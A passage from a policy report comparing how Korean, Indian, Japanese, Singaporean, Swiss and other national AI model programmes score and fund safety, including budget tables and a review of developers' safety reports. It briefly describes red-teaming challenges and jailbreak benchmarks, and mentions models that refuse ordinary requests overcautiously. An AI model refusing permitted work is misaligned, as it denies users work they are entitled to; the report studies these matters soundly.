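If SK Telecom had earned all 3.75 points and then lost them because its model answered every harmful request, its total would have fallen from 70.6 to 66.85, still above Motif's 65.8. Under the same assumption, Upstage would also have stayed ahead of Motif, with 66.15. LG would have fallen to 65.25 and been eliminated instead of Motif, but only because its lead was narrower, and it would still have had to lose more than 3.2 of the 3.75 points to fall behind.

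The result depends on what counts as safety. "Reliability" might mean resistance to false statements, which matters to ordinary users, so the table also shows the result with reliability counted as safety.

| Assumption | Points for safety | Teams certain to beat Motif without them |
|---|---|---|
| Seven equal areas, one for safety | 2.1 | SK Telecom, Upstage and LG |
| Eight equal areas, two for safety | 3.75 | SK Telecom and Upstage |
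| Eight equal areas, two for safety and one for reliability | 5.6 | None |

On the broadest definition, a team with no marks for safety could have been eliminated, but a score of zero is an extreme case. Halving a surviving team's marks in all three areas would have lowered its score by at most 2.8 points. LG, the lowest-scoring survivor, was 3.2 points ahead of Motif, so halving the marks would not have eliminated any survivor on any of these assumptions.

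Some of this could change if the areas are weighted unequally. SK Telecom finished 4.8 points ahead of Motif, and Upstage finished 4.1 points ahead. Upstage is therefore certain to survive scoring zero in both safety areas only if those areas make up no more than about 27% of the NIA benchmark. For SK Telecom, the limit is 32%. Equal weights would put the two areas at 25%, only slightly below Upstage's limit.

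Motif could not have saved itself by making its model safer, whatever the weights. It scored 12.7 out of 15 on the NIA benchmark, and a perfect score would have raised its total to only 68.1, still behind LG's 69.0.

A criterion's effect on the ranking depends as much on how far apart the teams score as on its official weight. The best and worst teams were 4.1 points apart on the index, 3.2 with professional users, 2.4 with the experts, 1.9 with the public and 0.7 on the NIA benchmark. The benchmark made up 15% of the marks but did very little to separate the teams, and safety was only part of it. LG did relatively well on safety, according to Kim, but came third both on the NIA benchmark and overall.

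A team preparing for the third stage would also look at where it can still gain points. The average team had 13.05 of the 15 NIA points, which left about 2 to gain across all eight areas. It had 9.5 of the 25 index points, which left more than 15, though these may be harder to win. A team that lost half the marks in both safety areas could make up for it by raising its index score by 7.5. Upstage's index score was 10 below Motif's, so a gain of that size was within the range Korean teams had already achieved.

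Safety's weight may have grown since the first round. The NIA benchmark was then worth 10 points out of 100, and Digital Today describes it as covering five areas, including safety. If the areas counted equally, safety was worth 2 points, and its weight had nearly doubled by August.

### The argument over the scores

Motif's elimination caused the biggest public argument about the scorecard. The company had the highest index score by 10 points but the lowest total. Motif objected that the formula had shrunk a 16-point gap with LG to about 4 points, and that users who knew which company had made each model might have favoured famous names (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry replied that the project was about practical use as well as performance, and that the companies had agreed to the criteria.

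Neither side's case was about safety. If the ministry had given Motif what it wanted, the index would have had more weight and the NIA benchmark might have had less.

In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, 서 (2026) reports experts' other suggestions for the third stage, including a wider range of benchmarks and measurable standards for usability, such as response times and running costs. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted to use the Artificial Analysis index as a pass-or-fail test or cap its weight at 20% to 30%. Lee warned that giving it a larger role would optimise the national budget for a foreign leaderboard. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, applied to national priorities. None of the reported suggestions was about refusing harmful requests or preventing misuse.

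### Experts, users and the AI Safety Institute

The expert panel had 35 points to give, so it could have made safety count for much more. Its published criteria were development strategy and technology (10 points), achievements and plans (10), and wider effects and contributions (15), with no points set aside for safety. The panel spent about five days reading the teams' documents and questioning them. Reviewers could have asked about red teaming under development strategy, but nothing required them to.

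After the first round, the ministry raised the last of those criteria from 10 points to 15 in response to demands for more attention to originality and practical use. The scorecard can therefore change when enough people complain, but the complaints so far have not been about safety.

The 25 user points may even discourage some safety work. Forty-nine heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public tried the models on websites and gave each one a mark from 1 to 5. A user asking ordinary questions will notice an unnecessary refusal much sooner than a missing safeguard, so a Korean team whose model became as overcautious as the smaller Apertus would probably have lost points here. Each mark is worth 3 points from the startup heads and 2 from the public. If overcautious refusals lowered a model's score by half a mark with each group, it would lose 2.5 points, two-thirds of everything it could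 earn in the two safety areas. This is only a calculation about incentives. Users may also have marked a model down for an offensive or plainly dangerous answer, and the published totals don't include their reasons.

Digital Today reports that NIA assessed reliability and safety in the first round with the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models and develops ways to test them. Kim and Money Today mention only NIA in the second round, so it is unclear whether the institute helped again.

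The institute's involvement is the best evidence that the Korean programme takes safety seriously. It gives some of the testing to a separate body, roughly as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. But separate testing can't do much when teams gain few points for safety. In the first round, the institute's safety findings went into a 10-point benchmark that also covered mathematics, knowledge and long texts. The published criteria did not require a team to fix the problems the institute found before advancing.

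A Korean team may do a lot of safety work that earns it no points, to protect its reputation, satisfy business customers or comply with the country's AI Basic Act, but the scorecard gives it little additional reason to do so.

### The frontier project

The ministry has decided that the contest is too small. Its next programme, the frontier AI project, is due to begin in 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. The ministry aims for a model comparable with China's best open ones. Ryu considers matching the richest American companies unrealistic.

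Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, breaks the full $3.5 billion down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia processors and 0.8 trillion won for training data. The breakdown includes no separate amount for testers, annotators or safety engineers.

The September budget plan allotted 3.85 trillion won to the processors and 0.8 trillion to about a trillion tokens of data, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. It also allotted 25 billion won to a programme for training generative AI specialists, about half a percent of the other two items combined. The National Assembly passed the final budget on 2 December. 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, puts the total for processors, data, talent and related support at 4.6 trillion won, so the main items seem to have changed little.

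The budget has no safety item, but the companies may still do safety work. Some of the data money could buy examples of good refusals, and computing is unlikely to be the obstacle. The Apertus team's charter stage took 256 GPU-hours, which 10,000 processors can supply in about a minute and a half. A much larger model would need more, but still a tiny part of what the project will have. The public money doesn't appear to cover people, such as Korean-speaking red-teamers and specialists in biology or computer security, so the companies would have to pay them from their own funds or from private investment.

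The ministry's wider AI budget has the same emphasis. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports a breakdown of the 2027 plan that Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained from the ministry. Models, computing and data would receive 6.149 trillion won, while safety and trust, which includes evaluation, red teaming, work against deepfakes and ethical assessments, would receive 27.4 billion won (about $20 million). The ratio is 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024.

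The ratio is less informative than it looks. Processors for the frontier project make up well over half of the larger figure, and hardware costs far more than testing. Without them, the ratio would be about 84 to 1. The 27.4 billion won for safety covers AI in general, so some of it will have nothing to do with national models, and it excludes the safety work that teams do with their own staff. The breakdown does show that the ministry is increasing its spending on capability much faster than its spending on safety. The larger category grew by 116% in a year, while safety spending grew by 36%.

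Conditions attached to the money could make up for the missing budget item, but the ministry had not settled them in October. It planned to invite applications once parliament approved the budget and to choose the recipients from February 2027. In an interview published by 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, Ryu and a colleague said that companies must find private investment to match the state's, that the Korea Development Bank will carry out a financial review, and that startups should have a fair chance. The ministry had not yet decided on the selection criteria, the companies' roles, whether to create a special company for the project, or the question of foreign investors. Neither official mentioned a safety requirement for the public or the private money.

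Private investors could supply more than two-thirds of the project's money. At a parliamentary hearing on 23 October, an opposition lawmaker put the project at 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. The ministry changed its own contribution from a grant to an equity investment, partly to avoid appearing to favour particular companies and partly so that the public can share in any profits. A funder can write testing requirements into either a grant agreement or an investment contract, but in an investment contract it has to negotiate with co-investors who may not want to pay for the testing.

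Safety work will matter more than in the current contest, because a more capable model can do more harm. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has justified the project partly by the need to respond to cybersecurity threats (Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). A model that can help defend a network can probably also help someone attack one.

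The frontier project also makes the current contest more important. A good score in February was originally worth 1,000 processors for a year, but it may now help a company win access to 10,000. The two finalists won't join the project automatically, but the ministry intends to consider the third-stage results when it chooses whom to fund, and is considering giving the finalists some form of priority. In October the ministry was still discussing the third-stage criteria with the teams.

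## Where the money goes in other countries

Korea's science ministry has published enough for outsiders to estimate what a safety mark is worth, but most other governments publish less. India's AI budget has a separate figure for safety. Public accounts of the Emirati, Japanese, Singaporean and Swiss projects give at most a total. BLOOM's main public grant was processor time.

A model's developer may do safety work even if the budget has no figure for it. Ordinary staff or unpaid volunteers may do the work, or another public body may pay for it. A published figure can also overstate spending, because a ministry may allocate money and never spend it.

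### India's seven pillars

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is 10 million, so this is about $1.2 billion. The budget has seven parts, which the government calls pillars, plus an allowance for overheads. MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), an answer to parliament from the electronics and IT ministry, gives the amounts, from which the shares follow:

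| Pillar | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |

Safety has the smallest allocation, a fifth of the allowance for overheads. The safety pillar is about 1% of the size of the Innovation Centre pillar, which pays for national models. Computing and the Innovation Centre together get 319 times as much as safety. The comparable ratio for Korea was 224 to 1, though the two ministries sort their spending differently.

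The safety allocation is worth a little over $2 million. Over five years, it would pay about 20 people ₹2 million a year each, with nothing left for equipment or travel.

These figures are plans. The ministry, MeitY, labeled the same column "Allocation" two months earlier in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). Actual spending has been far lower. The whole mission spent ₹19.24 crore in its first financial year, less than the five-year safety allocation alone, according to *India AI Mission* (2026) by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the second year, cut that to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the third. First-year spending plus the revised second-year budget and the third-year budget comes to about 18% of the five-year plan.

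The yearly figures are not split by pillar, so they don't show how much of the ₹20.46 crore has been paid out. The think tank found that much of the spending so far went to computing subsidies and that the other pillars received little attention. It put those subsidies at more than ₹1,100 crore, over 85% of it for Indian generative models. That total exceeds the whole mission's spending in its first two years, so it probably includes support the government had promised but not yet paid.

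MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) describes eight projects that the safety pillar had selected by early 2025. Two deal directly with the kind of model India is funding. One, at IIT Jodhpur, is working on making generative models forget specific material, and the other, Track-LLM, looks for gaps in existing tests of how organisations govern language models. The rest cover topics such as bias in medical systems, privacy, fairness certificates, and the analysis of human activity for security in crowded places. No project's description includes red teaming a model that the mission pays for. The second call came closer by inviting proposals for stress-testing tools and risk assessment.

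Counting the AI safety institute makes the safety budget look larger in most countries, but not obviously in India, because the ministry put the new IndiaAI Safety Institute inside the safety pillar. The institute is a hub that passes work to universities and other partners. IndiaAI, the government unit running the mission, invited them to apply for grants by June 2025. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) was still calling for one. Although it is only an opinion piece, it suggests that the hub had not yet convinced people that India had a working institute. The same month, Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, had pointed to a lack of Indian safety benchmarks.

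### The terms for Sarvam and BharatGen

A small safety pillar would matter less if the Innovation Centre required its developers to do safety work themselves. IndiaAI published its call for model proposals in January 2025, and the newspaper Janmabhumi reprinted the English text. IndiaAI asked for "Aggressive but Realistic" timelines, clear milestones, a strong team, useful applications and a sound budget. The government would pay teams as they reached their milestones. It considered proposals on a first-come, first-served basis and planned to close the call after six months or once it had chosen enough proposals.

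The call did include ethical criteria. Applicants had to commit to fairness, inclusivity and reducing bias, comply with data protection and IT law, and follow guidelines on security and ethical AI. They also needed a plan for maintaining and evaluating the model. But the text contained nothing about refusing dangerous requests, red teaming or testing before release. A team could perhaps have covered these under "ethical AI guidelines", but the call did not require it to.

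The call also did not give the criteria any weights. IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models* has a shorter list, which includes team capability, strategy, milestones, applications, scalability and finances but leaves out ethics. The list may only be an abbreviation, but it suggests which criteria the organisers considered most important.

Applicants had to break down their costs, and the call gave personnel, computing, datasets and infrastructure as examples. Safety testers could come under personnel, but if they had no separate heading, reviewers would struggle to see how much was budgeted for them, and a team could easily cut that amount.

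Another Indian state body, the navy, has asked for much more. The call for its model, iDEX's *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model*, requires the developer to deliver guardrails, evaluation, red teaming and monitoring, among other things. The navy intends to use the model itself, which gives it a more direct interest in how the model fails. But IndiaAI's call also gives the government a permanent licence to use the models for public purposes, so the government has a similar interest.

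Sarvam AI, the best-known recipient, received 4,096 Nvidia H100 processors, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. That report gives a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore towards a project costing ₹246.71 crore. PIB's later *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), from the government's press office, puts Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore.

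Those figures make it possible to estimate how much of the project was computing. In the government's January 2025 tender, the lowest price for this type of processor on a six-month booking was ₹139 an hour. At that price, 4,096 processors for 180 days would cost

4,096 × ₹139 × 24 × 180 = ₹245.96 crore

This is within 0.3% of the project's stated cost. The match could be a coincidence, and Sarvam's supplier may have charged a different price, but the simplest explanation is that the project's entire official cost was processor rental. In that case, the state's support included no money for writing refusals in Tamil or testing the model in Marathi. Sarvam has private investors and may well have paid for such work itself.

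It is less clear how much of the rental the government covered. The ₹98.68 crore is exactly 40% of the cost, which was the standard subsidy when the scheme began. Outlook Business reports that the government later offered to cover 100% for developers of foundation models, which would explain why the Press Information Bureau now lists the full amount as support. But the bureau has also said that support for startups covers up to 25% of their computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity.

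The 100% subsidy for training may not fully cover safety tests. An official told Outlook Business that the subsidy for inference, meaning the running of a finished model, would stay at 40%, and automated safety tests are mostly inference. If IndiaAI counts tests during development as part of building the model, the full subsidy would cover them. Otherwise, developers would have to pay part of the cost.

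The support for Sarvam may not be a gift either. In return for the processors, the company issued debentures to the government, which must convert into shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake in AI Startup Sarvam*. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, a 1-2% stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, and the full ₹246.72 crore is a little under $30 million. A shareholder with 2% can't make a company do much, so if the government wants safety tests, it will probably have to write them into the funding agreement.

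BharatGen, the university-led consortium, received much more. Agarwal (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*, reports that the ministry gave it about ₹989 crore, roughly two-thirds of that funding round. That is 48 times the safety pillar's five-year budget. An earlier government programme had approved ₹235.16 crore for the consortium. Neither figure has a published breakdown. Universities have salaried researchers, so BharatGen may find it easier than a startup to assign people to safety, but those researchers also have papers to publish and milestones to meet.

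By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 model proposals and approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects of all kinds, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The safety pillar has ₹20.46 crore for the whole mission, which is at most about ₹1 crore ($120,000) per model if it funds no other research. That might pay for one modest round of outside testing for each model, but not for testing in all 22 languages listed in India's constitution.

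### Processor time without a payroll

India's computing subsidies resemble France's support for BLOOM in 2022, when two French research bodies, CNRS and GENCI, granted time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. BigScience, the collaboration behind the model, valued the grant at about €3 million. Training used about 1.1 million GPU-hours.

More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience. Most were volunteers, though Hugging Face or other companies often paid their salaries. The value of the grant doesn't include any of this labour.

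The volunteers did a good deal of safety work in the broad sense. They debated where the training text should come from, documented the sources, removed some personal information, and wrote a licence that prohibits a list of harmful uses. These tasks suited an academic collaboration because people could divide them among working groups, do them part-time and publish papers about them.

Teaching a model to refuse takes a different kind of labour. OpenAI employed about 40 contractors in the same period to write model answers and rank outputs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The work was repetitive and needed consistent quality control. BLOOM covered 46 human languages, so a similar effort would have needed paid speakers of many of them. A project can't pay those speakers with processor time, and volunteers who joined to do research have little reason to rate thousands of answers in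 a language such as Yoruba.

The grant also had an end date. A collaboration can train a model on a borrowed machine and then disband, but users can report problems and get fixes only if someone stays to handle them. People could keep using BLOOM's published weights even if BigScience ended, and the licence relied on them to follow its terms. When France later supported Lucie, it provided cash as well as processor time.

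The theoretical worry about projects with free processors and little cash applies to BLOOM. The team's safety work was strongest where volunteers could do it and weakest where it required paid staff. It would still be unfair to conclude that the state grant made BLOOM less safe than it would otherwise have been. Few open models had much refusal training in mid-2022, and BigScience could not have trained a model of this size without the grant.

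### A state laboratory with private accounts

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, part of a government body called the Advanced Technology Research Council, employs the researchers who build Falcon. It could therefore assign a team to safety for years at a time, which BigScience could not do.

It is hard to tell from the institute's finances whether it underinvests in safety. The institute reported using up to 4,096 processors and about 7 million GPU-hours on Amazon's cloud to train Falcon 180B, its largest early model. At an illustrative $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $14 million, but the institute did not disclose what it paid. In 2024 the research council pledged $300 million to a new Falcon Foundation for open-source AI. That figure covers a wider programme and doesn't show what any one model cost.

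The institute does not appear to have published an annual budget for Falcon, a breakdown of costs between pretraining and post-training, or the number of people who work on safety. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of spending goes to safety or whether that share has changed. In Hart and colleagues' model, a state laboratory has less reason than a contractor to cut tests, but outsiders can't check that against Falcon's spending. They have to rely on what the institute reports about its models and on outside tests.

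The secrecy also makes public scrutiny harder. When an Indian ministry allocates 0.2% of a budget to safety, a member of parliament can ask why. Residents of Abu Dhabi have no comparable figure to question, and neither do the many people abroad who download Falcon.

### Japan's 1,800 questions and answers

Japan supports models through several ministries. The economy ministry's GENIAC programme, which began in 2024, runs rounds in which developers compete for help with the cost of processors. It also helps them obtain data and brings them together to share what they learn. None of this support is specifically for safety, but a related competition, GENIAC-PRIZE, includes a theme on finding and reducing the safety risks of generative AI. Japan has thus treated safety partly as a separate problem, with a prize open to anyone. The prize may produce good tools, but it doesn't oblige GENIAC's model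 developers to use them.

The National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo was one of the first developers to receive GENIAC computing. Since 2023 it has organised LLM-jp, an open group of academic and corporate researchers who build Japanese models. NII's research centre for language models receives money from the education ministry under a project named for the transparency and reliability of generative AI. That project also pays for building models, so its total budget does not measure safety spending.

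LLM-jp has a safety group that meets twice a month. Its online workspace had 342 people by May 2026, according to Suzuki (2026), though many probably only follow the discussion. The group's main product is AnswerCarefully, a collection of sensitive questions with reference answers. People wrote every item by hand, without templates, and included topics that cause particular trouble in Japan. The answers are meant to be useful while avoiding harmful content.

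*大規模言語モデルにおける安全性の実現* (Sekine, 2025) shows how a 2024 version of LLM-jp's model responded to a request for a very cruel way to kill someone. Without training on safety examples, the model listed ten methods and then advised the reader to put safety first. After training on 244 examples, it declined in one sentence. With about 900, it apologised, declined, and explained that it could not teach people to do harmful and dangerous things.

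This is a single question chosen for a talk. It shows that a few hundred examples can change a model's response to a blunt request, but not how often the model refused or whether someone could get the ten methods by rewording the request. The group published 946 examples in April 2024 and 1,800 that September. In *AnswerCarefully*, Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) found that training on the data made a Japanese model's answers safer without making its ordinary answers less useful. They also used the collection to test 12 Japanese models, so the work benefited other developers.

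Such data costs little to produce. If each question and answer took half an hour to write and check, 1,800 would take 900 hours, or about six months of one person's time. Even three times that work would cost far less than training a large model. A lack of money is therefore a poor excuse for not training a national model to refuse everyday harmful questions in its main language.

Defending against deliberate attacks costs more. Suzuki describes the questions as fairly simple ones that an ordinary user might think of, chosen because the group wanted broad coverage quickly. The group has since built other collections, including one of attacks on language models and another for filtering toxic documents. Sekine (2025) reports that it supplemented the handwritten examples with about 68,000 synthetic items for its 172-billion-parameter model. Once people have decided what a good answer looks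 like, machines can produce more examples cheaply. In February 2026 the group added 85 harmless questions to check whether models refuse too much.

### A benchmark that the developers share

A team that writes its own safety data and then tests its model on similar questions will tend to overrate the model. Sekine (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, argues that evaluating their own models is difficult for developers, and perhaps dishonest. The JAI-Trust project is building a shared Japanese benchmark for the safety and security of generative AI. It grew out of a discussion among developers and researchers in summer 2025 and began that autumn. About 60 people attended the first meeting.

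The project has ten working groups, whose subjects include bias, false information, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), leaks of private data, AI agents and robots. One group is building the software to run the tests. Members come from universities, state institutes and companies such as NTT and Mitsubishi Electric. By May 2026, 122 people had joined the online workspace for active members.

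NII's language-model centre paid for most of the project in its first financial year. The work moved under Japan's AI Safety Institute in the second, which began in April 2026. The money pays for processors, data and tools, and most participants are volunteers. Sekine does not give the amount.

A public institute now oversees a test that no single developer controls, roughly as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. But Sekine, who leads the project, works for both the safety institute and the centre that builds LLM-jp, and employees of other AI companies lead some of the groups. Developers know where models fail, so a benchmark made without them would probably be worse, but they might choose tests their own models can pass.

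Relying on volunteers also limits what the institute can demand. A company may lend an engineer for a few hours a month to build a benchmark, but it is less likely to lend one for three weeks before a rival's launch. Regular testing needs staff, and the government intends to hire some. In December 2025 the prime minister called for the safety institute to grow to 200 people, about the size of Britain's, according to Saito's *ベンチマーク構築プロジェクトへの期待* (2026). The same instructions called for Japan to develop a general-purpose model for robots and other machines. Governments rarely order both on the same day, though the instructions did not require the testers to approve the model.

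Other public bodies do related work. A register from Japan AISI (2025) lists projects at AIST, a large state research institute, to design evaluation methods, build prototype tools and run trial tests. These projects don't appear in the budgets of LLM-jp or GENIAC.

### Singapore's testers

Singapore separates model building from testing more clearly. In 2023 it announced S$70 million (about $52 million) for a programme shared between SEA-LION and other work, such as a speech model. The announcement gave no separate amount for safety.

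The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state agency that helps fund the programme, has organised much of the public testing. In late 2024 it ran a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. The challenge began with an event for 54 experts in culture and language from nine Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). More than 300 people from seven of those countries then took part online. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives the total as over 350.

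The participants tried to make four models produce stereotypes about groups in their own countries, in English and regional languages. The models were SEA-LION, Claude, Llama and Aya (GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*). The experts alone found more than 1,000 prompts that produced stereotypes, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. SEA-LION's developers got human testing in several languages, alongside much better-funded rivals, without having to pay for it from their own budget.

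*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) counts the challenge among the largest public exercises of its kind. It focused on bias, so a model could do well in it and still help a user plan a fraud. A government that wants a culturally accurate model will naturally test for cultural offence first, which fits the prediction that national pride favours this kind of safety work. But Singapore's next challenge, which had over 80 participants from 14 countries, tested whether AI applications leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

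Singapore's AI safety institute also led a joint test with counterparts from countries including Japan, South Korea, France, Britain and Kenya. The 2025 exercise covered ten languages and used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and a judge model checked the answers. This spreads the cost sensibly, since a Kenyan institute can find Swahili speakers much more easily than a Singaporean one. Each country also gets tests it did not have to write alone.

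The exercise tested Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, from the French company that France and Germany had backed. It did not include SEA-LION, but the results are still relevant to the SEA-LION team because some versions of its model build on Gemma. The ten languages included Malay but not Lao or Khmer, for which the SEA-LION team had to build its own benchmark. Sharing works best for languages that staff at a well-funded institute speak.

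Singapore's figures depend heavily on whether its safety institute is counted. The institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, which the government set up at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million. Without that money, there is no published safety amount to compare with the S$70 million. Counting all of it puts safety at 42% of the combined S$120 million. That is much too high an estimate of spending on SEA-LION's safety, because the centre also works on privacy technology and other kinds of trust, and tests many models. The published totals don't show how much lower the accurate figure would be.

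### Switzerland's shared staff

The Swiss AI Initiative, the university programme behind Apertus, receives computing time from the national supercomputing centre and money from the board that oversees the country's federal technical universities. It has access to more than 20 million GPU-hours a year on the Alps supercomputer, which Apertus shares with many other projects. There is no published figure for how much of the computing time or money goes to safety.

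Unlike BigScience, the initiative could draw on university researchers and engineers already on salary. They designed the data filters, wrote the instructions for the judge model and organised the tests before release. Their safety work would appear in university accounts as ordinary pay. The two government bodies that examined Apertus for security and weapons risks have their own budgets, and Swisscom, a telecoms company in which the state holds a majority, hosts the model for business customers. A safety line in the model's grant would therefore have left out much of the safety work.

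Processor time was more than sufficient for the automated parts. In India's tender, the type of H100 that Sarvam received cost as little as ₹170 an hour without a long booking. At that price, the 256 GPU-hours of the smaller model's charter stage would cost about ₹43,500, or $500. A hundred repetitions would cost about $50,000, less than a Swiss researcher's annual salary.

The weakness of this arrangement is that safety work depends on people choosing to do it. The Swiss team wanted to show it could build a model responsibly, and expert institutions nearby were willing to help. A less interested team could have accepted the same processors and money and done much less, because a general research grant doesn't set aside anyone's time for safety.

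### The lines side by side

In the table, "none found" means that the programme's public description gives no separate amount for safety. It does not mean zero spending.

| Programme | Named safety line | Amount | Share without a safety institute | Share with one | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Safe & Trusted AI | ₹20.46 crore | At most 0.2% | 0.2%, since the institute is in this pillar | Universities and other grant recipients; developers with their own staff |
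| BLOOM | None found | Not published | Unknown | France had no such institute in 2022 | Volunteers, many on an employer's salary |
| Falcon | None found | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | The state laboratory's staff |
| GENIAC | None found in the model support; a safety theme in GENIAC-PRIZE | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Funded developers; prize entrants |
| LLM-jp | A safety group, and JAI-Trust from 2025 | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | NII staff, paid writers and volunteers; the AI Safety Institute from 2026 |
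| SEA-LION's programme | None found | Not published | Unknown | At most 42%, counting all of the Digital Trust Centre's S$50 million | AI Singapore, IMDA, the safety institute and outside testers |
| Apertus | None found | Not published | Unknown | No institute counted; two federal bodies tested the model | University staff, federal experts and a security company |

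## What developers report about their safety work

Budgets seldom show how much safety work goes into a national model, but developers describe some of it. For most models, they publish a technical report explaining how they built and tested the model, and a model card, which is a shorter page for people who want to download it. Developers choose what to include in these documents, which serve as advertising as well as evidence.

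Korea allows the fairest comparison, because LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage all published reports in January 2026 while competing for the same ministry's support and facing the same deadline. The three reports differ in how much safety work they describe, which suggests that the ministry's rules alone don't determine how much teams report.

### BLOOM and the early Falcons

BigScience tested BLOOM for bias and toxicity in 2022 and relied on licence restrictions to address deliberate misuse. Neither BLOOM nor BLOOMZ, a version further trained to follow instructions, had preference training, in which a model learns to favour the answers that people or a judge model rate more highly.

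Bias and toxicity tests check whether a model harms an unsuspecting reader, for example by completing a sentence with a stereotype or an insult. They don't measure whether the model will help someone plan a crime.

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute also left much of the safety work to others, advising users of its instruction-following Falcon models in 2023 to develop their own guardrails. Neither developer's early work is a fair standard for judging a model released in 2026, because teaching a model to refuse has since become cheap and familiar.

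### Eight questions

The table covers the three Korean reports from January 2026, Upstage's report on its next model, and the report on Apertus 1.5. "Reported" means that the developers mention the work, even if only in a single word. "Not reported" means only that they don't mention it in the technical report, though they may do so in a model card or another document. "Unknown" means that the question is open.

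| Question | K-EXAONE (LG) | A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | Solar Open 1 (Upstage) | Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of harmful or private data | Reported, as legal compliance | Reported, for personal data | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |
| Refusal training | Reported, as "safety" | Not reported | Reported | Reported, as "safety" | Reported |
| Preference training on safety | Reported | Reported as not done | Reported | Reported | Reported; final stage reported as not done for the 70B model |
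| Safety benchmarks | Reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |
| Safety tests in the local language | Reported | Not reported | Not reported | Reported, as part of a general comparison | Reported |
| Human red teaming | Unknown | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Unknown | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |
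| Outside testing | Unknown | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |

All the Korean teams filtered their training text, but mostly for quality. Upstage, for instance, scored documents by how suitable they were for teaching schoolchildren. A filter like that probably also removes a lot of abuse and pornography, but a clear chemistry text could pass it even if readers could misuse the information.

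Apertus is the only model with "reported" in every row. Its team also published problems that developers who only wanted to advertise would have left out, such as the smaller model's overcautious refusals and the software fault that caused the larger model to miss its last stage.

The table treats a single word and a whole chapter alike, so the Korean reports need a closer look.

### Solar Open 1: a method without results

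Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes its safety training in detail. The company divided risky requests into 38 categories, including weapons, fraud, child safety, surveillance, political manipulation and unregulated professional advice, then decided how the model should respond in each.

The model refuses requests that are clearly meant to cause harm and offers something safer. In one of Upstage's training examples, a user asks which materials are most common in bombs. The model declines, explains the legal and physical dangers, and suggests textbooks or university courses on reaction rates and thermodynamics. In another, a user claiming to be a journalist asks how to get into a government financial institution's systems. The model declines but offers to discuss general security principles and how ethical hackers test for weaknesses.

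A flat refusal can harm a user who is suicidal. On topics such as suicide, Upstage uses what it calls safe completion: the model responds with support and crisis hotlines but gives no instructions. When a user asks for a story whose hero overcomes problems through self-harm, the model proposes one in which the hero finds professional help. Upstage takes a similar approach to political controversies and professional advice, where the model gives balanced general information.

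The company also tried to prevent needless refusals. It used WildGuardMix, a public collection of safety data, as a source of harmless questions that look dangerous, and wrote answers to them that followed its policy. Such a question might be about a historical atrocity or a medical research topic.

After training on example answers, Upstage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from the scores they receive. This had two phases:

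1. The first used about 200,000 prompts to improve reasoning in science, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. It had no safety component.
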